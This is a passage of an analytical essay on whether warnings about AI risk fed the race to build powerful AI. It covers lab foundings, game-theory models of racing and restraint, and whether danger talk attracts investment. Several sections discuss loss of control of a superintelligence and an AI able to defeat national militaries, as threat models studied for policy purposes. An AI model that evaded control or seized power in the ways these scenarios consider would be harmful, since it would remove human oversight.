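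The remark may be true even though it was a taunt, but the documents from 2015 are better evidence than something said eight years later. In those documents, Altman praises Bostrom by name and does not name Yudkowsky. He does refer to "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, about whether people could keep a superhuman AI confined, which Yudkowsky had made well known. This reference is consistent with Yudkowsky having had an influence, but it doesn't establish that his influence was critical.

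### What the lawsuit settled

Much of this correspondence is public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. He alleged that they had broken their commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit, after he had put $38 million into its early years. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

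The jury decided the case on the deadline, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Without a judicial finding about what the founders meant, the emails remain open to interpretation. The parties also had reasons to choose emails that suited them. In its own account of the founding, OpenAI highlighted a November 2015 message in which Musk questioned the nonprofit structure. It also released a later one in which he argued that only Tesla, his car company, could hope to rival Google, and that even Tesla had only a small chance of being a counterweight. "It just isn't zero," he wrote, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk could sincerely have believed this whether he was frightened of Google or wanted to own the laboratory.

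### The companies that came out of OpenAI

Amodei, Musk and Sutskever all worked at OpenAI or helped found it before they started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, so these companies are not independent cases. If warnings led to the founding of OpenAI, they also contributed to the founding of the other three.

Amodei has explained his reasons at the greatest length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he began as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. He soon became so troubled by the risks that he wondered whether to work on AI at all. By his account, concern about AI's risks shaped the company he later founded, although warnings did not bring him into the field.

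He also rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He reasoned that if the risk depends on what developers do, a company that made careful choices could lower it for the whole industry. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish its safety methods for others to use, and responsible practices would attract the best staff, which would push rivals to copy those practices.

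In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and he launched xAI the same year. He argued that an AI designed to understand the universe would be safe because it would find people interesting. Fortune (2023) noted that by November he was offering the chatbot Grok as a rival to ChatGPT while still being known for warning that AI could endanger humanity. He had fallen out with OpenAI years earlier, so a wish to compete with it would explain xAI about as well as fear of AI would.

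Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Like Altman when he first planned OpenAI, they responded to the danger of AI by starting another laboratory.

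### How a warning becomes a reason to build

The reasoning behind several of these foundings is often shortened to "better us than them". Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Superhuman AI could be catastrophic.
2. Somebody will build it whatever we do.
3. The outcome depends a great deal on who builds it, or how.
4. We would build it more safely than the people who would otherwise get there first.
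5. By joining in, we would not add more danger than we remove.

Altman's blog posts supplied the first and third steps of the argument, and his email to Musk added the second, that superhuman AI is coming anyway. The first step alone is a reason not to build it. To a reader who also accepts the second, staying out looks like leaving the danger to somebody worse.

Founders say the least about the fifth step, but an invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose Google is certain to build superhuman AI, with a 20% risk of disaster if it does so first. A more careful newcomer would have an even chance of building it first, with a 10% risk. If the newcomer competes and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies test less, and this adds six percentage points to the risk whichever company wins, the overall risk is 21%. The newcomer has then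 increased the risk, even though it is still the safer of the two companies.

Now suppose both companies come to believe an estimate that doubles the risks, to 40% for Google and 20% for the newcomer. If competition still adds six points, joining lowers the total from 40% to 36%, so the newcomer should now build, whereas under the earlier estimate it should have stayed out. But if the risk added by competition also doubles, to 12 points, joining raises the total to 42%.

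The second step matters just as much. If the original figures hold, competition adds no risk, and Google has only an even chance of building superhuman AI, then the risk is 10% without the newcomer and 12.5% with it. The risk rises because the newcomer will build superhuman AI even in the cases where Google would not have.

Critics have attacked the other steps too. The essay in Slate Star Codex, which the Future of Life Institute also published, objected that OpenAI's founders and their interviewer talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were an ordinary tool. If nobody can control the machine, it matters much less whose machine it is, and the third step fails. Someone who believes that careful developers are more likely to control it can still accept the step, but then the case for joining depends more on technical skill than on good intentions.

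The fourth step requires founders to judge their own trustworthiness, and they can't all be right that they are safer than the others. Brockman and Sutskever used the argument against Musk when he wanted more control of OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Anyone who distrusts the existing laboratories can use the same reasoning to start another one, and so can staff who lose trust in the new laboratory.

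### What would have happened without the warnings

The founders' accounts of their motives should be read with some skepticism, because it flatters people who run powerful companies to say that they started them to protect humanity. In the online discussion *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging?*, one participant recalled a remark that Altman tends to say whatever is useful for his goals. That is hearsay, but it is a reasonable caution about any chief executive. Altman's blog posts are more credible than most such statements because he wrote them before he had an AI company to promote. His first email to Musk is also more credible because it was private, but it was a pitch to a rich man who had recently donated $10 million because he was afraid of AI, so Altman had good reason to emphasize the danger of AI and concerns about Google.

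Others were already putting money into AI, so the strong claim would not follow even if the founders were sincere. Brockman wrote in the February 2016 emails that Google was paying one researcher $765,000 a year in cash and stock, Facebook was paying another $800,000, and Apple was offering $550,000 in cash. By September, Microsoft was offering OpenAI $60 million worth of computing power for $10 million, partly to promote its cloud service. Facebook fits the strong claim especially poorly, because it was building up a large AI laboratory under a chief executive who thought the warnings were far-fetched.

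A defender of the strong claim can answer that these companies wanted better products, and that racing towards superhuman AI is a different activity. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says that in 2015 it seemed "kind of crazy" to expect any profit from AI, and that OpenAI's donors probably never expected to see their money again. If so, donors who feared AI may have funded work that businesses would not yet have funded. The same commenter thinks OpenAI turned to commercial investment because it could not otherwise afford enough computing power to keep up with DeepMind. On this account, the warnings could help start the race just by keeping a laboratory funded until its results attracted investors who cared about profit.

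Commenters on the email archive disagree about how easily OpenAI might never have been founded. One thinks that history "turned on a knife edge": OpenAI would not have launched without Musk, and Musk might have stayed out if he and Page had understood each other better. Another replies that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves, and without the quarrel with Page would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead. If so, the warnings gave ambitious people a respectable reason to found a laboratory they would have founded anyway, perhaps a few years later.

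Defenders of the laboratories often appeal to replaceability, the idea that refusing to do something makes little difference if somebody else will do it anyway. This reduces both the blame and the credit a founder deserves. If another company would have built similar systems at the same time, Anthropic's models added little danger, and its safety work could have helped only where the other company would have been less careful. The argument also doesn't account for delay. If the other company had built its systems three years later, there would have been three more years for safety research.

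Another reply is that safety researchers need to work on the most capable systems, which the laboratories let them do. Amodei goes further and claims that a company run as he describes could make the total risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. As his one piece of evidence, he describes asking recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

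That would be a real effect, and outsiders could check it by comparing when each company adopted a given practice. But Amodei gives no figures, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. He also admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured that acceleration or the benefit of the practices Anthropic has spread, so we don't know whether the company has lowered the total risk. Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down.

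Some evidence could still distinguish the strong claim from the weak one. Records from inside Google and Facebook might show whether they planned to pursue superhuman AI before OpenAI existed, and how much they raised their spending because of it. The strong claim is probably wrong if they already had such plans, but much more plausible if Google sped up mainly in response to laboratories founded by people who feared AI. Investors' records might also show whether anyone outside Yudkowsky's circle was ready to fund DeepMind in 2010.

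The public evidence so far supports the weak claim well for OpenAI, where people wrote down their fears before acting on them. The claim is plausible for Anthropic, but the evidence is largely Amodei's own word. The evidence for DeepMind is thinner, and the best of it concerns an introduction to an investor. The strong claim remains a conjecture. An intermediate possibility is that the warnings brought the race forward by some years without being necessary for it, but the emails do not show how many years.

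## How estimates of danger and of rivals' progress feed or calm a race

Founders who reasoned "better us than them" mostly treated their rivals' plans as fixed. But the rivals were making the same calculation, and each developer's best choice depended on what it expected the others to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, and a hypothetical two-player game shows how much a published estimate can change them.

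### Two players and a shared disaster

The two players, which can be companies or countries, each choose whether to race towards very powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6, the value of slower and safer progress. If either or both race, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both players with −20. If there is no disaster, a player who races alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning the 10, so each gets 5 on average.

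A lone racer gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, for an average of 10 − 30p. A player who holds back while the other races averages −20p, and if both race, each averages 5 − 25p. The last column of the table shows how sure a player must be that the other will hold back before holding back becomes the better choice.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
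|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 8.5 | −1 | 3.75 | holding back never pays |
| 15% | 6 | 5.5 | −3 | 1.25 | 89% |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | −6 | −2.5 | 41% |
| 50% | 6 | −5 | −10 | −7.5 | 19% |

At a 5% risk, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is stable only if a player who broke away would end up worse off, which requires 10 − 30p to be less than 6, so p must exceed about 13%.

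A mutual race is also stable, at any p below 1. When the other player is already racing, holding back doesn't prevent the disaster and gives up the chance of the prize, so 5 − 25p is always more than −20p. A credible estimate above 13% makes restraint possible without making it certain. Raising the estimate further helps because each player then needs less confidence in the other. (If q is that confidence, holding back pays when q(30p − 4) is greater than (1 − q)(5 − 5p).)

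Who knows about the estimate also matters. Suppose two governments each receive a secret report that the risk is 20%. Each now has to be 67% sure that the other will hold back before holding back itself, but for all it knows, the other still believes the risk is 5% and will race. Exchanging the reports might not be enough, because one government could doubt that the other believed what it read, or suspect the other of having such doubts. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Announcing the estimate in front of both governments comes much closer to this than briefing them separately. Even then, each has to expect the other to hold back.

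An estimate of danger changes p, while a forecast of a rival's progress mainly changes trust, because news that the other side is close to very powerful AI usually suggests that it is racing. One document can change both. Suppose two players believe the risk is 20% and each is 75% sure that the other will hold back, so both hold back. They then read a report and conclude that the risk is 30% and that the other side is well advanced, which lowers their confidence in each other to 35%. At the higher risk, they need only 41% confidence to hold back, but they have less than that, so both race, even though they now think racing is more dangerous.

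The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If instead one racer creates a 20% risk and a second raises the total above 36%, a player does better to hold back even when the other is racing.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a fuller game of this kind. Two states can each race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. The model keeps that figure fixed and varies how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be.

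Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about how to build the technology. According to the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is then stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A mutual race is also stable up to about 8.9 times, as in the invented game above 13%. Beyond that, a state should pause even if its rival races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. Pausing can be the better response to a racing rival partly because the model assumes that a state that pauses may still win, and would win safely. That assumption doesn't fit a moratorium well, because under a moratorium nobody would build superintelligence.

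If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model with a more hopeful result for moderately hostile competitors. In that model, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure partly on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so a published risk estimate has become part of the case for a moratorium. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Citing opinion polls, open letters and official statements, they also argue that governments see more danger in AI than they did in 2023. They assume in their model that both states take the same view of the danger, and leave differing beliefs to later work. But published estimates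 often create such differences, and a warning that persuades only one side may have no effect, because that side still expects the other to race.

### Knowing who is ahead

Developers can use benchmark scores, release dates and timeline forecasts to judge how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that such information can make a race more dangerous even when it is accurate.

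In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its "enmity" towards the others is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If its enmity is 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own.

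The model's outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. A small cut from full safety would bring a team no more benefit than harm, so neither team makes one, and the probability of disaster is zero.

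If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk, and the probability of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead, up to a limit of 1. For example, a leader with a capability of 1.5 against a rival's 1.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level a rival that took no precautions could overtake it. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the probability of disaster is then 42%.

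Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but in their model public information can also reduce the risk if the teams are less hostile and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. In the first example, where nobody knew any team's capability, the risk was zero with two teams but would be 60% with five.

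Because the highest score always wins in this model, a leader with a close rival will give up almost all its safety for a tiny advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states compete, and a number m, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is about 2.718. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows large, the higher score almost always wins, as in the earlier model.

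When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners. In the main example, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures how much capability rather than luck decides the winner, is above about 6. At that level, a state whose capability score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. If progress in AI depends more on luck than that, it is safer for everyone to know who is ahead than for each state to know only about itself. It is never more dangerous for states to know nothing at all, but developers can hardly avoid learning something about their own abilities.

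Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe it is high when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about how to build the technology. If so, a forecast that makes powerful AI seem close and the way to build it seem certain may encourage corner-cutting, even if it contains nothing about who is ahead.

These two models apply to forecasts of rivals' progress but not to warnings about danger. A warning would matter to a team that underestimated how much risk it adds by cutting safety, but every team in the models already knows the exact amount.

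### Why readers may overreact to a public estimate

Morris and Shin had mainly central banks in mind when they wrote *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), but the unknown quantity in their model could also be the risk from AI. In the model, each of many people wants to choose an action that fits the facts and is also close to what everyone else does. A number r between 0 and 1 measures how much they care about matching the others. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal. Both signals contain random errors.

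If y is the public signal, x is a person's private signal, and a and b measure how precise the two are, the best action is

(ay + (1 − r)bx) / (a + (1 − r)b).

Suppose a survey puts the risk from AI at 30%, a company's own tests suggest 10%, and the two are equally reliable. A company that cared only about the facts would act as if the risk were 20%. If r, which measures how much the company cares about matching the others, is 0.75, the survey gets four-fifths of the weight and the company acts as if the risk were 26%. This is rational, because the survey is the better guide to what the others will do. The company knows they have read it but doesn't know what their own tests showed. But if the survey is wrong, all the companies make much the same mistake.

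Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off on average, because they rely on it too much. Svensson (2006) replied in *Social Value of Public Information* that this happens only under very unusual conditions. People have to care more about matching one another than about the facts, and the public signal has to be at least eight times as noisy as the private ones. He thought a central bank's information was very unlikely to be that poor.

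His eight-to-one limit applies to a small improvement in an existing public signal, and the test is stricter when the alternative is to publish nothing. With r at 0.75, a public signal does more good than silence only if it is less than twice as noisy as the private ones. A survey of researchers could fail this test, because a developer's unpublished tests may be far more informative about its next model. But the developer may know little more than anyone else about the chance of human extinction over the coming decades.

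People who want to differ from one another, like the drivers looking for an empty road, instead give too much weight to their private information. Developers who copy each other's pace are more likely to overreact to the public estimate. Morris and Shin's model assumes that people's actions don't change the quantity they are estimating, so it can explain why companies might respond too strongly to an AI risk estimate, but not how their responses would change the risk.

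### Races that outlasted the estimates behind them

In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief, boasting in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of these missiles by 1959. Khrushchev hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete, but it hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of the missiles, compared with its own 40.

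The United States responded to the mistaken estimate by taking the lead, which helped make the estimate false. But the estimate does not explain the whole build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning that the gap was in its own favour. Some of the orders may have been hard to cancel by the time it learned this.

The wartime project to build the atomic bomb involved estimates of both danger and a rival's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, though some kept worrying until after the first test. The fear that Germany would get the bomb first was a reason to hurry. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the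 bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the Americans still went ahead.

### Race talk about AI

In 2017 Russian president Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race carries its own risks, in addition to those of a real race. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

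The best-known later example is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Their paper, *The Manhattan Trap*, counts him among those who want a US-led coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first.

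In the invented game, this claim corresponds to a larger prize for winning alone. If that prize is 20 instead of 10, mutual restraint is stable only when the chance of disaster is above 35%, up from 13%. A reader could therefore accept a frightening estimate of the danger and still conclude from the same essay that the United States should race.

Five months later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The timing is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission. Altman had argued in a July article that democracies should control the future of AI, and Amodei had called in October for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". The commission could have taken the idea from any of the three, or arrived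 at it independently.

A recommendation to Congress also doesn't amount to a programme. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet significantly affected military or industrial policy. They thought the dominant view was that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China, which they stressed didn't require a race to superintelligence. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues still described relations between the powers as mainly competitive, although they thought a moratorium might be closer than most people assumed.

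Katzke and Futerman argue that essays like these give China good reason for alarm. Chinese strategists emphasise stability in which each nuclear power remains vulnerable to the other's retaliation, and an AI that could disable China's nuclear forces would end that stability. Their argument is an inference from Chinese thinking about nuclear weapons, not evidence of how any Chinese official read Aschenbrenner or the commission.

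Americans make similar inferences about China. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion and develop superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this to argue that the United States would give China "an enormous advantage" if it stopped alone. The think tank was treating one company's plan as evidence that China as a whole was racing.

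Some of the people who talk about an AI race also benefit from that talk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese "global dominance". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that defence contractors and the government offices that buy weapons gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. He makes a similar charge about warnings of catastrophe, including *AI 2027*, and thinks both hopes and fears about AGI help to sell products and policies. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at close to zero, which few people in the field would accept, but the incentives he describes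 would exist even if he were wrong about that. Those incentives are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

### The objection that the race is real

Someone who thinks the race is real can reply that forecasters only report it. States and companies were already competing over AI when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, six years before Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so it cannot have started the competition. Alibaba's billions are also real, whether or not anyone describes them as part of a race. If a rival is racing, hiding this from a government would only leave that government unprepared.

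This is a good objection to the claim that essays created the race, but essays may still affect it. In the invented game, a forecast that both sides will race comes true if both believe it, but so can a forecast that both will hold back, provided the danger is above 13%. An observer who saw both sides racing couldn't tell whether they could have held back. Contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) make a similar point. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think talk of an arms race matters less for its accuracy than for its power to fulfil itself by narrowing political choices.

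Competition can also be real without a decisive prize for the winner. An essay in Lawfare points out that others quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. If copying reduces the lone racer's prize in the invented game from 10 to 8, both sides have less to gain from racing, and mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of about 7%.

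Evidence from inside governments would help to show whether a forecast influenced a race or only described it. Influence would be more likely if officials had cited the forecast when they approved new spending, or if spending had jumped after the forecast without any new information about the rival. The public record on *Situational Awareness* contains little beyond its popularity and the order of events.

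### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman grant that states might be tempted to race. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

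A race could lead to war. If superintelligence could make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, that country would have good reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The state running the project could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could also keep the project secret, which would be very hard given the data centres and energy involved, or let rivals believe they might win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Protecting the project from espionage would preserve the leader's advantage but give rivals more reason to attack.

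Losing control of the AI is another danger. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the state that built it. To give anyone a decisive lead, AI would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to respond, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end the liberal democracy that supporters of a race want to protect.

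They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma: each state prefers mutual restraint to everything else, including winning alone, and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last two figures the wrong way round for the usual layout, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

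Much of the conclusion is built into these numbers, because they give a lone racer so little. Katzke and Futerman write that both states would prefer not to build superintelligence given a "non-negligible probability" of one of the three dangers. A 5% chance of disaster is hardly negligible, but at that level each player in the invented game still gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman's case is stronger when the dangers are combined. If each of the three had an independent 5% chance and was as bad as the disaster in the game, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, just enough to make restraint stable.

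In another of their examples, the decision to build superintelligence depends on two published figures. Suppose the United States is about to build it and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, which the United States considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back if it came to believe that its own risk of losing control was 25%, or that the chance of China building superintelligence was only 5%.

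A forecast alone can't easily change that second belief, because each government has a motive to hide what it is doing. Katzke and Futerman therefore want an agreement with inspections. A state could publicly promise to hold back if the other does, but they consider such promises relatively weak commitments. They are more optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That separation is harder to believe in now, because frontier developers sell AI to the public and also use it to speed up their own research. Even after investigating from inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how fast the company's AI was improving.

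## Whether talk of danger attracts money and talent

Racing to build very powerful AI is expensive. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners such as Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), and it can meet them only if investors and customers keep paying. Some critics think people who warn about AI have helped raise this money, intentionally or not.

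The supposed mechanism starts when someone warns that AI could soon overpower humanity. Readers infer that AI will soon be extremely capable. Investors then expect it to be profitable, governments expect it to be useful in war, and ambitious engineers decide that no other work is as important. The money and recruits let developers build faster, which brings the danger closer. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an investor might accept that AI will be powerful but expect competition to eliminate the profits, or the money might go to companies that already had plenty.

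### Powerful and dangerous

A warning of this kind can raise an AI company's value to investors by convincing them that AI will soon be powerful, and lower it by convincing them that AI will be dangerous. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 20% chance of being worth $200 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so it is worth $40 billion today. After reading a warning, the investor thinks powerful AI is closer and raises the chance of success to 30%, but also sees a 10% chance that an accident or a ban will wipe the company out first. The company is now worth 0.9 × 0.3 × $200 billion, or $54 billion. The warning has raised its value by $14 billion, although the danger alone would have lowered it by $4 billion. With the same increase in the chance of success, the warning would lower the company's value only if the chance of its being wiped out were above one in three.

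A risk of human extinction might not affect how investors choose between companies. Extinction would make shares in supermarkets as worthless as shares in AI companies, so the risk gives investors no reason to move money from one to the other. Lawsuits, bans and public anger are different because they would hurt AI companies in particular.

If warnings attract capital, they probably do so mainly because they imply that AI will soon be powerful. Companies can make that claim without mentioning danger, and they often do. But mentioning danger might make the claim more believable, because people expect a company to boast about its product, and someone who calls the product terrifying seems to have less to gain.

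### Moore's law

The best-documented case of a forecast guiding investment comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that the growth would continue. He later changed the period to two years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the American chip industry's trade association used this prediction, known as Moore's law, as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies, investors and governments could plan years ahead around the same dates. In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

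Moore was well placed to know, but his remark doesn't show how much slower chips would have improved without the roadmap. The parallel with AI is also incomplete. Moore's law predicted how powerful chips would be and when, without warning of any danger, so it supports only the claim that forecasts of power attract investment. Companies could also check it against each new generation of chips. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 can't be checked as regularly, although trend lines on AI benchmarks come closer to allowing this.

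Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND think AGI forecasts have similar effects. They write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent, but they give no example from AI. By "pessimistic" they seem to mean that AGI is far off, since a forecast of disaster would hardly make anyone complacent.

Forecasters treat investment as one of the more informative signs of where AI is going, because investors are risking their own money. But if forecasts helped attract that money, a forecaster who treats it as independent confirmation is partly counting the same forecasts twice.

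### Marcus's "own goal"

Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI. He says these people gave AI companies free publicity, which was persuasive because they were nominally independent and had influence in Washington. He thinks this made the companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be" and encouraged the White House to see language models as critical to the nation's survival.

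Marcus's main example is a quarrel between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military. By Marcus's account, Amodei refused to let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, and Hegseth got OpenAI to sign a contract full of loopholes instead. Marcus says Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". His caution is appropriate, because he names no official or investor who acted on a warning.

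Marcus also thinks the companies grew rich on a promise they haven't kept. Publicity would be a natural explanation for their wealth if they had little to sell. But WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from customers paying for Claude, a family of AI models they could already use, whatever they believed about AGI.

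Marcus's argument is more plausible for Anthropic's early years. Its founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars after leaving OpenAI in 2021, and the company didn't launch Claude until early 2023. Investors had no sales to go by, so their beliefs about the future of AI must have mattered more. Some of those beliefs may have come from people who were warning about AI's dangers.

### The charge that companies use danger to sell

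Marcus writes that mostly good intentions led to this point. Other critics accuse the companies of stressing danger on purpose. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, from a partisan newsletter, describes Anthropic's warnings as commercially useful because they can "help to hype a reportedly $2 trillion IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). The article also grants that most people in the field who warn about AI are sincere.

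Some critics also say that companies want strict rules because small rivals couldn't meet them. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, says that Anthropic wants Washington to hold back its competitors before Meta's open models catch up. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, made a similar argument in the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Other critics call talk of extinction a convenient distraction. In an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that armies already use AI to kill people.

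The accusation that AI companies talk about danger to create hype assumes that such talk attracts investors. But a company that wanted rules to keep out its rivals could profit from a warning even if the warning put off every investor.

Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) rejected all three versions. Alexander argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and cited the AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. He listed people who had given up money or jobs to warn about AI, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. His list of independent experts is a little too generous, since it includes Hinton, who worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

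Alexander also showed that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley later told The New Yorker that in one meeting Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money. In that meeting, at least, talk of danger seems to have got in the way of fundraising.

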